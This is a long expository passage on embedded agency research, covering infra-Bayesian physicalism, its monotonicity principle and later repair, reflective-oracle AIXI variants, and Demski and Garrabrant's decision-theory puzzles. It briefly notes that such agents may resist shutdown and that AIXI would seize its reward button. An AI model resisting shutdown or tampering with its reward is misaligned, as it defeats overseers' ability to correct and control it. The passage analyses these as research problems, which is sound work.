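The same argument applies to physicalist agents, which give little weight to the hypothesis that a real boundary separates them from the world. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring complexity relative to the agent's own source code, which would make the two views about equally simple and might let a Cartesian algorithm reason like a physicalist. They say the argument may not carry over to agents with limited computing power, because these can be intelligent relative to a bounded prior without having a long program. They guess that the size of the physical description would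 create a similar penalty for such agents.

Kosoy later weakened the reply further. An agent that can run programs on a computer might be able to run a short version of its own source code, and could then refer to itself with a short description. In the toy example Kosoy gave Filan, AIXI has access to a computer with a halting oracle, on which AIXI itself is a short program. Some Cartesian agents might therefore discover physicalism on their own. Kosoy still sees some advantage in building agents as physicalists from the start. And if agents do discover physicalism on their own, anyone who wants to predict their behaviour will need the theory, because their hypotheses will be very different from the ones their designers had in mind.

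## What physicalism requires of preferences and what it has not proved

The bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because of how it tests a contribution. A smaller set α means the physical world settles more facts, so the universe runs more computations. The test changes the outputs and discards the weight wherever the new outputs fall outside α. If we take a contribution that passes and shrink its sets α, keeping the true outputs y inside them, the test discards more weight and leaves a smaller contribution. A physicalist hypothesis includes every contribution smaller than one it already includes, so the altered contribution also passes. The agent must therefore always allow for more computations than its hypothesis requires, up to the case where the universe runs every program.

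The agent can have reason to make a computation run, but it gains nothing by preventing one. Suppose a program simulates a person in pain and then outputs 0 or 1. The agent can connect the program to a lamp that displays the output, or leave the lamp green whatever the output is. It assigns a loss of 5 if the universe runs the program and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent connects the lamp, the program has to run, so the loss is certain to be 5. If it doesn't, the program might be running anyway, so the worst-case loss is also 5 and the agent has no reason to prefer either option. Now suppose the simulated person is happy, and the agent loses 5 only if the program *doesn't* run. Connecting the lamp then brings the loss down to 0.

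Kosoy and Appel prove this in general. For any loss function, they raise each loss to the highest among the cases where program outputs are the same and the universe runs at least the same computations, and they show that the worst-case expected loss under a bridge transform does not change. They therefore require from the start that an agent's loss never rises when the universe runs more computations, which is called the monotonicity principle.

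### Two coloured rooms

When a reader asked for an explanation without symbols, Kosoy gave the example of a selfish agent with no memory that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Leaving aside cases where the universe settles only part of a computation, it runs the agent's decision in neither room, in one of them or in both. The principle then imposes four inequalities on the loss L:

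L(neither) ≥ L(red only)

L(neither) ≥ L(green only)

L(red only) ≥ L(both)

L(green only) ≥ L(both)

The agent may prefer green to red by any amount, but neither must be the worst case and both must be the best. Now suppose the red room is a torture chamber, and the agent would rather not exist than be there. If it exists in both rooms, it takes the average. These preferences break two of the inequalities, and the worst-case rule replaces them as follows:

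| What the universe runs | Loss the agent started with | Loss that governs its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Red only | 9 | 9 |
| Green only | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent now does nothing to avoid the red room if the alternative is not existing, and nothing to stop someone from adding the red room to the green one.

For any selfish agent that obeys the principle, death is the worst outcome, and Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. Any rule for combining the agent's copies must also treat an extra copy as harmless. In their own construction, the loss depends only on the best-off copy, so a thousand miserable copies don't increase it if another is comfortable. Other rules are possible, such as a sum over programs. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Creating a separate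 world that contains only suffering can't make matters worse, because the principle doesn't allow any world to be worse than the absence of one.

Kosoy and Appel consider an AI that learns a person's preferences and acts on the monotone version of them. They expect nearly optimal results in all probable scenarios. The AI would choose wrongly between extinction and something worse, but they argue that if those are the only options, something has already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no incentive to. The one exception they mention is a compromise between users in which Alice gets a separate world that contains what Bob would consider atrocities.

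The first part of this defence overlooks gambles. Suppose one plan carries a 1% chance of permanent torment for everyone and another a 2% chance of extinction, and both otherwise turn out equally well. A monotone agent prefers the first plan however terrible the torment is, since it can't count torment as worse than extinction. An agent can face a choice like this even if nothing has gone wrong beforehand.

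### Four possible responses

Kosoy and Appel found the principle odd themselves and listed four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. They preferred the response that perfect physicalists must obey it but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution didn't require us to be, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically privileged. We would then need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with extra assumptions about which of several copies "I" will be.

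Kosoy later worked out a version of this for an AI that serves a user. Each hypothesis includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations, and the loss can depend on these actions and observations without being monotone. But the map is a bridge rule for the user, so it brings back the complexity that physicalism was supposed to remove. It could also lead the AI to believe that it is in a simulation. Kosoy doesn't count this as an alignment failure, because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. That judgment seems too generous if simulators are trying to manipulate the AI, since the manipulation works just as well when the user shares the mistake.

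Another possibility was that the formalism was wrong. Kosoy and Appel saw an easy fix, which was to keep only the members of the bridge transform in which the universe runs as little as possible. They rejected it at the time because more detailed hypotheses would no longer lead to narrower conclusions, which they expected to harm learning in some way.

They also suggested that no agent can be certain of death. An agent has never died before, so a reasonable prior leaves some probability that experience continues, and apparent death then ranks above the worst case. On this account, someone who would rather die than suffer has a prior biased towards not believing in death. This response preserves the mathematics but misdescribes people. A patient can refuse painful treatment precisely because they are sure that death is the end, and evidence against an afterlife wouldn't change their mind.

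The remaining option is to accept the principle. One reader defended it by arguing that evolution gave us an intense aversion to some kinds of suffering because that usually kept our ancestors alive, and that preferring non-existence is a side effect. Even if this history is right, it doesn't show that the preference is a mistake, since evolution also produced the preferences that the principle allows. Accepting the principle means giving up the view that a world of pure misery is bad, and few people would do that for a definition that its inventors call tentative in places.

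About a year after the paper appeared, Kosoy called the conflict between monotonicity and human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. Every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something philosophically strange, but infra-Bayesian physicalism remained Kosoy's best guess about naturalized induction.

### Removing the principle

Kosoy eventually adopted a form of the repair that the original paper had rejected. Marcus Ogren sets it out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. A hypothesis is now directly a set of contributions over pairs (y, α), with no physical states. It must meet two conditions:

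1. y always belongs to α.
2. If you replace y with s(y), for any function s, and discard the weight wherever s(y) is outside α, the result is still in the hypothesis.

The second condition means that a hypothesis can't include the claim that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe computes it. It also means that if one program's output determines whether another runs, the universe must run at least part of the first program. For example, if a computer starts a weather simulation only when a password check succeeds, the universe must run the check to determine whether the simulation runs.

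Physical theories are still useful for constructing hypotheses. Ogren calls the original bridge transform "liberal" and defines a "conservative" one, which starts from the members of the liberal transform whose sets α are as large as possible, then adds whatever the second condition requires. In Kosoy's description, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. With the always-green lamp and an unknown output, the liberal transform allows {0}, {1} and {0, 1}, while the conservative one allows only {0, 1}. The agent that wants to prevent the simulation of a person in pain now expects a loss of 5 if it connects the lamp and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't connect it. A selfish agent can also care about all its copies in many ways.

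Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis that meets the two conditions, but it loses the guarantee that learning more only narrows down the possibilities. Suppose the agent with the always-green lamp learns that the program's output is 0. As with the liberal transform, certainty about the output now forces α to be {0}, so the universe counts as running the program. The agent had ruled this out before learning the output, though the liberal transform allowed it even then.

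This seems a good exchange, since an agent that is sometimes wrong about which programs are running is better than one that can't care. But the agent's confidence that a program isn't running comes from a default assumption, not from evidence. Kosoy thinks the old asymmetry survives in what an agent can learn. It can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits the guarantees anyone can prove. If we fear hidden suffering, an agent that assumes by default that there is none may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter.

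### Do two agents have to agree on what is running?

The repair also makes an older difficulty worse. Suppose a teacher has worked out the output of a program and a pupil hasn't, and both apply the conservative transform to the same green lamp. The teacher concludes that the universe runs the program, and the pupil concludes that it doesn't. Under the liberal transform they wouldn't contradict each other, because the pupil would still allow for the teacher's conclusion.

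Kosoy and Appel's idea about memory suggests the reply that the universe does run the program, because the teacher's brain contains the answer, and that the pupil was wrong to leave the brain out of the description. This reply makes the facts objective, but only by treating the pupil's confidence as unjustified, and a pupil can't list every brain and notebook in the universe.

Kosoy and Appel hoped for an agreement theorem, which would matter for alignment because a user and an AI with the same loss function may still pursue different things if they disagree about which computations are running. It might also rule out hypotheses that the AI finds convincing but a user would be irrational to believe. In a later review of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy still describes the bridge transform as giving the information a physical theory implies "from the perspective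 of the agent".

### Learning without regret bounds

The original paper proved no regret bounds for physicalist agents, although infra-Bayesians had treated such bounds as the test of a theory of agents. Its claim that physicalists should learn faster because they don't need bridge rules is therefore a conjecture. Kosoy and Appel suggested starting with the easy case, in which an experiment that sacrifices little reveals the true hypothesis. In 2025, after monotonicity had been removed, Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest gap in the theory. Even defining a kind of regret that physicalist agents could hope to keep low was still left for future work.

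Kosoy has since proposed a definition. It starts from the view that an agent can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because the world contains traps, but can learn about mathematics by running programs. The agent consists of a Learner, a Simulator and a Controller. During training, the Learner tells the Simulator which computations to run and sees the results, but receives no outside observations. The Learner then writes a program for the Controller, which interacts with the world. The definition requires the average shortfall from the best available program to go to zero as computing time grows.

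An agent that meets this criterion plans about as well as its prior over physical hypotheses allows. The prior can use credal sets, so it needn't include the true distribution as a single hypothesis, but if the prior excludes the truth, the criterion doesn't correct it. This guarantee is weaker than the regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits, where the agent learns from the world. Kosoy's proposal doesn't include an algorithm that meets the criterion.

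The definition also requires the Learner to ignore the side effects of its simulations, because unlimited experiments would otherwise be impossible. One side effect is "mindcrime", harm to people whom the agent simulates while it thinks. Ogren considers the handling of mindcrime an advantage of physicalism, since physicalist agents care about a computation wherever it runs, but concedes that fear of mindcrime may interfere with learning. One of Ogren's suggestions is to let the agent disregard mindcrime on a single trusted computer. That would make learning easier, but the agent is most likely to do the harm on that computer.

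### The prior, infinite spaces and cost

Testing the claim about bridge rules requires a simplicity prior, and Kosoy has only sketched one. Each hypothesis would be a machine that can look up program outputs in two computational universes and decides whether the physical world rules out the second, given that the first is correct. The machine could rule out the second only after looking up a program whose output differs between the two. This restriction would stop a short hypothesis from distinguishing between universes without computing anything, but nobody has used the sketch to calculate how many bits a physicalist agent saves.

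The original paper assumed finitely many programs, physical states and time steps. In infinite spaces, a tiny change in a hypothesis can change which programs run. Suppose a lamp's brightness is 0.5 if a program outputs 0 and 0.5 + ε if it outputs 1. For any ε above zero, however small, the exact brightness reveals the output, so the universe runs the program. At ε = 0, the brightness no longer reveals the output, and the universe need not run the program. By early 2023 Kosoy had defined a type of infinite space that seems suitable for the transform. The definition uses maps in which each coordinate of the result depends on only finitely many input coordinates, and each input coordinate affects only finitely many coordinates of the result. In 2025 Ogren still worked with finite sets but expected the generalization to infinite spaces to go smoothly.

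No one has established how much computation the bridge transform takes. Applying the definition directly is infeasible even for small problems. Four programs with yes-or-no outputs give 16 computational universes, 65,536 possible sets α and 16¹⁶ (about 18 billion billion) functions s to check. There may be shortcuts. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* questions whether the definition should use every function s at all, since its results rely mainly on being able to move from any computational universe to any other.

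Kosoy and Appel also left open how to define a loss in terms of a theory that involves chance. An example is a preference for diamonds when the definition of a diamond depends on random events. The quantum work doesn't settle this, because it uses probabilities to describe what the agent believes and defines losses by what observers experience.

### What the quantum test showed

The quantum extension is the most developed application of the theory, and it also shows the effects of monotonicity. The highest probability that the universe runs a copy of the agent with any given history is always 1, because a fuller description might reveal such a copy. The analysis therefore uses u, the highest probability that *no* copy sees a certain event. If the textbook probability of the event is p, the main theorem places u in this range:

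1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ u ≤ 1 − p

When p is close to 0 or 1, both limits are close to the textbook value of 1 − p, but in between they can be far apart. If an agent measures a particle that is equally likely to be found in either of two states, the limits are 0.13 and 0.5, and in the simplest model u equals the lower limit. For each result, the probability that the universe runs a copy of the agent that sees it is then at least 0.87, so the probability that both copies exist is at least 0.73.

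This affects decisions. Suppose one result leaves the agent content forever and the other leaves it in permanent misery, with a loss of 1 per step. The textbook expectation is 0.5 per step. A selfish physicalist who counts only the best-off copy expects about 0.13, because it suffers the loss only if no contented copy exists. By ordinary standards, it would take this gamble much too readily. The two approaches agree on the best policy's long-run average loss if the agent can always get from any state to any other, so the disagreement concerns irreversible events, as with traps. Kosoy has said the quantum result still needs rechecking for the non-monotonic version, which doesn't force an agent to count only its best-off copy.

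The theory does better in Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which a friend measures a particle inside a laboratory and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend assumes that the first measurement collapsed the quantum state, the friend can expect two results of Wigner's measurement to be equally likely when Wigner correctly expects one with certainty. The friend may then choose an action with a high loss. According to the quantum analysis, a physicalist friend picks the right action.

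However, the model has an explicit boundary between agent and environment, and its only computations are those of the agents' policies. It also assumes that the policy affects the physical world. A full treatment would derive that connection from a "theory of origin" explaining how the agent came to exist in a universe with those laws, but no one has formalized one. The test therefore supports the bridge transform as an account of quantum measurement, but it leaves out the feature of embedded agents that physicalism was meant to explain.

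### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's main use for the theory is an alignment proposal first called PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation and now Computational Superimitation. The AI would use the bridge transform to find out which programs the universe runs, identify the agents among them, including its user, and infer what the user wants. Under the original theory, it would have had to attribute monotone preferences even to a person who thinks some lives are worse than none. The non-monotonic version removes that requirement, but without regret bounds no one can prove that such an AI would learn the right preferences or act on them safely.

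Kosoy, speaking also for the research group CORAL, hopes to build a superintelligent AI on some version of this proposal, but only if the theory is much more developed, researchers have validated its assumptions mathematically and in scaled-down models, and waiting longer is infeasible because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause. Kosoy also says that the group will support a global moratorium that would apply to its own work.

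## Which embedded agency problems each programme counts as open

Like the infra-Bayesians, Demski and Garrabrant thought that the results of 2016 left most of embedded agency unsolved, even though Garrabrant was the lead author of *Logical Induction*. Their survey divides the subject into four clusters: how an agent should choose, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can build or become a more capable successor that keeps its goals, and how it can stop its own parts from working against it. They list open problems in all four and say that nobody yet understands any of them even in theory. The only obstacle for which they credit anyone with a general solution is the grain-of-truth problem.

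Researchers who extend AIXI with reflective oracles make stronger claims. Leike and colleagues use the word "solution" in their title, and Wyeth and colleagues say they solve the grain-of-truth problem. Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI with a reflective oracle "neatly resolves" the learning failures they study. Meulemans and colleagues claim a solution for agents that are part of the universe they model. These claims all concern whether a learner's hypotheses can include a world containing equally capable learners, which is a small part of what Demski and Garrabrant ask for.

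Demski and Garrabrant object to reflective-oracle agents' need for unlimited computing power because assuming it can remove the thing they want to understand. AIXI succeeds by updating over a list of worlds that includes the real one, and they think an agent smaller than its world faces problems "different in kind" from approximating that. They don't mind that nobody could run the algorithm. They imagine a programmer who objects that an abstract model is too slow to run and a theorist who replies that the model is only there to help us understand something, and they side with the theorist.

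### Agents that predict themselves

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses cover how the world responds to its actions, but not which actions it will take. Several recent versions of AIXI predict both. One is Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. It keeps a mixture ξ of environments and a mixture ζ of policies that it might be following. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow ζ.

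Self-AIXI therefore searches only one step ahead, but each choice improves a little on what ζ alone would have done. If ζ learns this pattern from the agent's history, it will predict further improvements, and the agent's estimates will reflect better play beyond the next step. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to programs that train a model to imitate their own computationally intensive searches, and to people, who make plans without knowing what strategy they will end up following.

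For this to work, ζ must include the policy that the agent follows, which itself depends on ζ. This is a grain-of-truth problem with a single player. Catt and colleagues assumed a suitable class of policies without constructing one. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies a program can carry out with a reflective oracle form such a class, using much the same argument as for best responses in games. The environments may use the same oracle.

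This gives the agent consistent beliefs about itself but doesn't complete the proof that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as an agent that plans all the way ahead. The proof also needs a technical condition on how the agent behaves outside its usual course of play. Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts, so it treats the two as unrelated. Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI" instead applies a single Solomonoff mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI can fail to learn a world that repeats each action back to it. In that world, the total probability that the Cartesian mixture gives the percepts stays above a positive constant, so its log loss is bounded. For certain sequences of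 actions, the joint mixture's probability approaches zero and its loss grows without limit. This happens because Bayes' rule also gives more weight to hypotheses that predict the actions well, even if they predict the percepts badly.

Wyeth and Hutter mention a mixture that avoids this failure. It removes the action predictions from each joint hypothesis and scores the rest only on how well it predicts percepts. Whatever the agent does, this mixture never falls more than a fixed number of bits behind either of the other two.

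Joint AIXI's own behaviour is outside its hypothesis class, so Wyeth and Hutter's negative result supports Kosoy's view that losing realizability causes real problems. They favour a different remedy, enlarging the hypothesis class with a reflective oracle until it contains the agent. They class infra-Bayesian physicalism among the "more extreme departures" from AIXI and leave it outside the scope of their paper.

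### Universes that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea of joint prediction furthest. Their agent's beliefs are a mixture of "universes", each a probability distribution over its whole sequence of actions and percepts:

ρ = Σ w(λ) λ

The agent updates the weights twice each round, first when it sees its own action and again when it sees the resulting percept. Because it updates on its own action, it treats that action as evidence about other agents.

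Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent gives probability q to universes in which the opponent is an exact copy, and otherwise expects an unrelated opponent who cooperates half the time. If the agent's own choice doesn't affect q, the two actions are worth

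cooperate: 3q + 1.5(1 − q)

defect: q + 3(1 − q)

and cooperating is better if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. A Cartesian agent holds the opponent's move fixed while it compares its own, so it defects whatever q is.

A simplicity prior makes such similarities likely from the start. The description of a universe in which two agents run the same 10,000-bit program needs to include that program only once, so the prior gives that universe far more weight than any particular universe in which the second agent runs an unrelated program of the same length. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff-style prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

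Their convergence theorem applies Blackwell and Dubins's result to universes. If ρ dominates the true universe, the agent's forecasts of its own future actions and percepts merge with the truth. But the true universe depends on the prior, because giving one hypothesis more weight may change how the agent acts, and so change the universe that the prior has to include. A designer therefore can't specify the true universe before choosing the prior, and needs a hypothesis class that contains the universes that result from using it.

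One way to get such a class is to let every universe be a program with access to a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also offer a new construction, the "reflective universal inductor". Given a bit b, a number p and a history h, its oracle reports whether the mixture ρ assigns a probability above p to b coming next after h. The oracle must answer correctly, except that it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

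This definition is circular, like that of a reflective oracle, because ρ averages over programs that consult the oracle. To prove that a consistent oracle exists, Meulemans and colleagues restrict the programs. Before writing each bit, a program must calculate a limit on its number of queries without using the oracle, and then stay within it. Learning agents can still meet this restriction, because ten queries are enough for a program to locate the probability of the next bit within about a thousandth, and it can then plan a fixed number of steps ahead and act on the result. The class therefore includes universes whose inhabitants forecast with ρ, and a second theorem shows that ρ learns to predict every universe in the class.

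A reflective oracle assigns the probability of non-halting programs to one output or another, which can distort the mixture in ways unrelated to simplicity. The new inductor leaves that probability out, but its query limit allows only approximate planning over a fixed number of steps. Agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future, and a single oracle also supports agents with different priors.

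All these agents still need the true world to be in their hypothesis class. Reflective oracles and the new inductor guarantee that adding the agent to a world doesn't take that world out of the class, but not that our world was in the class. Kosoy's objection to unlimited computation also remains.

The three positions compare as follows:

| Problem | Demski and Garrabrant | Kosoy and Appel | Researchers using reflective oracles |
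|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Open for agents smaller than their world | Partial hypotheses, with regret bounds in settings without traps | A class that contains its own learners, if the world is in it |
| Locating oneself | Open | The bridge transform, without regret bounds | Hypotheses already take the agent's viewpoint |
| Logical uncertainty | Open, with logical induction as an early attempt | Partial beliefs about program outputs, at unknown computational cost | The oracle supplies the answers |
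| Changes of ontology | Open | Losses defined on computations, but not yet for theories that involve chance | Rewards arrive as percepts |
| Counterfactuals | Open | Worst case over predictions of the agent's choice | Conditional forecasts, reliable for actions the agent takes |

### Finding oneself in the world

Demski and Garrabrant describe the difficulty in naturalized induction as a mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". One could give an agent knowledge of itself from introspection, separate hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They doubt that this is the right structure, and remark that it's not how we imagine babies learning. Kosoy and Appel agree that bridge rules are the wrong approach, and replace them with the bridge transform.

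Meulemans and colleagues largely bypass the problem. Each of their universes may contain many agents, but it generates the actions and percepts of one particular agent, so that agent never has to work out which part of the universe it is. If the underlying program simulates physics, it also needs instructions for locating that agent's camera and limbs in the simulation, which make the program longer. Kosoy's complaint about the complexity of bridge rules therefore applies to these universes as much as to ordinary Cartesian hypotheses.

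Joint prediction does help with another part of being embedded: the world can interfere with the agent. Suppose a robot's arms jerk at random whenever its battery falls below 10%. A universe can include this fact because it describes both the robot's actions and its surroundings. A version of the agent that plans one step ahead and then relies on its forecast of its own later actions will recharge in time. The version that optimizes its entire future policy ignores that forecast and assumes it will always do what it has planned. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, whose surroundings can change how she thinks, would be safer with the first version.

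Copying makes it harder for an agent to locate itself, and Demski and Garrabrant list reasoning about one's copies among the open problems. Kosoy uses copies in an argument for infra-Bayesianism that doesn't depend on the size of the world. Suppose one robot starts in state A. At each step, a robot in A moves to B, and a robot in B becomes two robots, one in A and one in B, both with the original's memories. After two steps, one robot remembers A, B, A and the other remembers A, B, B. After three steps there are three robots, and two of them have memories that begin A, B, B. The share of robots with that beginning has gone from 1/2 to 2/3, and over the next two steps it becomes 3/5 and then 5/8, although no robot's past has changed. So no single distribution over histories is right for a randomly chosen robot at every step.

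In this example the shares settle at about 0.618, and Kosoy found that an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis can describe the long run when there are finitely many states and the robots have no choices to make. This no longer works once the robots can choose between actions. Suppose one action, "toss", puts each robot in A or B with equal probability, a second copies every robot in A, and a third copies every robot in B. If the robots always toss and then copy A, each pair of robots becomes, on average, two that remember the toss landing on A and one that remembers B, so a randomly chosen robot will remember A from about 2/3 of its tosses. If they always copy B instead, the figure is 1/3. To the robots, the result of a toss seems to depend on what they do afterwards, and a Cartesian hypothesis can't express this because its forecasts depend only on the past.

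Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypothesis for this case involves an imaginary adversary who picks a time and guesses the robots' policy up to then. The hypothesis simulates a population that follows the guessed policy, picks one robot at random from those present at that time, and gives the agent that robot's observations. As in counterfactual mugging, a wrong guess leads to the best possible reward, so the worst case is always a correct guess. If agents can learn this hypothesis, the average robot late in the process does about as well as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy expected no policy to achieve a better average but had not checked this.

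The argument still works if some robots count for more than others, as long as the weighting is fixed. Kosoy concludes that a theory of knowledge doesn't have to settle how to count minds. The basic model doesn't cover robots that lose memories, but Kosoy sketches an extension in which agents need not fully trust what they remember.

This argument would stand even if an agent could hold an exact hypothesis about its world, since the laws governing the robots are simple and could easily be among its hypotheses. The argument does not rule out probability altogether, because a Bayesian can assign probabilities to whole populations without contradiction, which is how one arrives at the figure of 2/3. The Bayesian would then need some way to get from beliefs about a population to a decision by one robot. Meulemans and colleagues define a universe as a joint distribution over actions and percepts,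 so it can also pair "copy A" with a figure of 2/3. But their theorems are about one continuous history, not a branching population.

### Unknown consequences and changing concepts

Demski and Garrabrant argue that logical uncertainty affects ordinary science as well as mathematics. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis according to how likely the hypothesis made the observed result. If you can't calculate what a theory of turbulence predicts for a certain wing, you don't know how far to change your confidence in the theory when you see the wind-tunnel result. They consider putting a prior on mathematics and updating on each new proof, which fails because no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior of this kind therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the beliefs swing back and forth as the proofs come in.

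They would accept as a solution an account of good reasoning under mathematical uncertainty that plays the role immunity to losing bets plays for a Bayesian. A bounded reasoner can't be completely immune, because someone who has worked out different consequences can always find a bet that exploits it. Logical induction requires only protection against bets that a trader can find quickly. Kosoy and Appel judge beliefs about computations by whether they lead to good actions. Researchers who use reflective oracles have no theory of this kind of uncertainty, because their agents get the answers from the oracle.

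A related problem is what Demski and Garrabrant call an "ontological crisis", in which an agent discovers that something it values doesn't appear in its improved model of the world. For example, people value friends, houses and chairs, none of which appear in a list of particles, but people who learn about particles still care about their friends. A solution would explain how goals stated at one level of description carry over when the levels below change. They also ask how an agent should move between models at different levels when the models partly contradict each other.

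A physicalist agent's loss function is defined on computations, so the agent can keep exactly the same loss function when it switches from a classical to a quantum model of physics. This is an advantage over a goal stated in terms of particles, at least for anyone who accepts that a simulated chair is as good as a real one.

In the work based on reflective oracles, reward is part of each percept, so the agent can revise its theory of physics without changing its goal of receiving more reward. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it whenever it does something they like, AIXI's best plan is to take control of the button. Demski and Garrabrant prefer agents that judge a plan by applying their current utility function to its expected results, because such an agent sees no merit in tampering with that function. This brings back the question of how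 to state the function in concepts that will survive a change of theory.

### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactuals become difficult when an agent can reason about its own code. Demski and Garrabrant's main example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it proves one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10.

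Surprisingly, this agent takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If there is a proof of P, the agent will find it and take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and an if-then statement with a false condition is true. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5, and giving it more time to think doesn't change its choice.

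An agent can misjudge its options even if, as is commonly suggested, a real agent is never quite certain what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects such a malfunction to end in disaster, so it keeps going left. Forcing the agent to experiment at random isn't a complete remedy either, because a rare action can have different results from a consistent policy. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might benefit the agent because the interviewer can't foresee it, but a settled policy of stealing would lose it the job. The agent could therefore wrongly conclude from its experiments that it should adopt that policy.

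The agents of Meulemans and colleagues are vulnerable to the cosmic-ray problem. Their theory requires ρ to give every action a positive probability after every history, and including one universe of pure noise in the prior is enough to meet this requirement. Suppose the agent gives 99% of its weight to the true universe, in which it always goes left and earns 0.6 per step. The other 1% is on a noisy universe, in which it goes left or right at random and earns 0.5 on average. To evaluate going right, the agent must condition on an action that never occurs in the true universe. This leaves only the noisy universe, so the agent expects 0.5 from going right and goes left instead. It therefore never learns what going right would actually earn, which might be 0.9.

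This agent has a grain of truth and forecasts its own life correctly, so the convergence theorem holds. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, though those beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Proving that the agents approach an equilibrium based on the true similarities between them requires additional conditions.

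Infra-Bayesian agents avoid the false proof in the $5 and $10 problem. Kosoy found that, at least for credal sets, the maximin rule is equivalent to a rule from proof-based decision theory. For each action, the agent finds the highest reward guaranteed by its beliefs together with the assumption that a perfect predictor expects that action, then takes the action with the highest guarantee. Because the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, its beliefs never rule out any action, so it can assume "I take the $10" without a contradiction from which anything would follow. The agent is guaranteed $5 if it assumes it takes the $5 and $10 if it assumes it takes the $10, so it takes the $10.

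However, the construction starts with a table of the reward for each action in each state of the world. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the right answer always looks easy from outside, once someone has separated the agent from the rest of the universe, and they consider making that separation most of the work. Physicalism attempts to make it by considering what would differ if the agent's program gave another output, whereas the rule for the $5 and $10 problem assumes it has already been made.

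The programmes also disagree about observations that an agent might have made but didn't. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob knows how Alice reasons. He states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses nothing on low cards and $1 on high ones, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, p is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. Before the draw she would like to commit to hiding every card, but once she holds a low card, showing it costs nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents.

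An agent that follows the rule of Meulemans and colleagues picks the best action given what it has already seen, so in a single game it shows the low card. Meulemans and colleagues set aside theories that choose whole policies because those are hard to formalize in their setting. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats Bob as a reliable predictor still considers the case where the card was high. It hides the low card because hiding loses 25 cents on average and showing loses 50.

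Demski and Garrabrant find this kind of answer attractive but see two difficulties with it for an embedded agent. The first is that it relies on an earlier self that can foresee every possible situation, whereas a real agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. The second is that this earlier, less capable self must choose a response to everything it might observe. Ten yes-or-no observations can form 1,024 sequences, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to choose a yes-or-no action for every sequence. Partial hypotheses ease the first difficulty because they can leave unforeseen details open. The second remains because an infra-Bayesian agent still has to work out what it would have done, and how well it would have fared, in branches that never happened.
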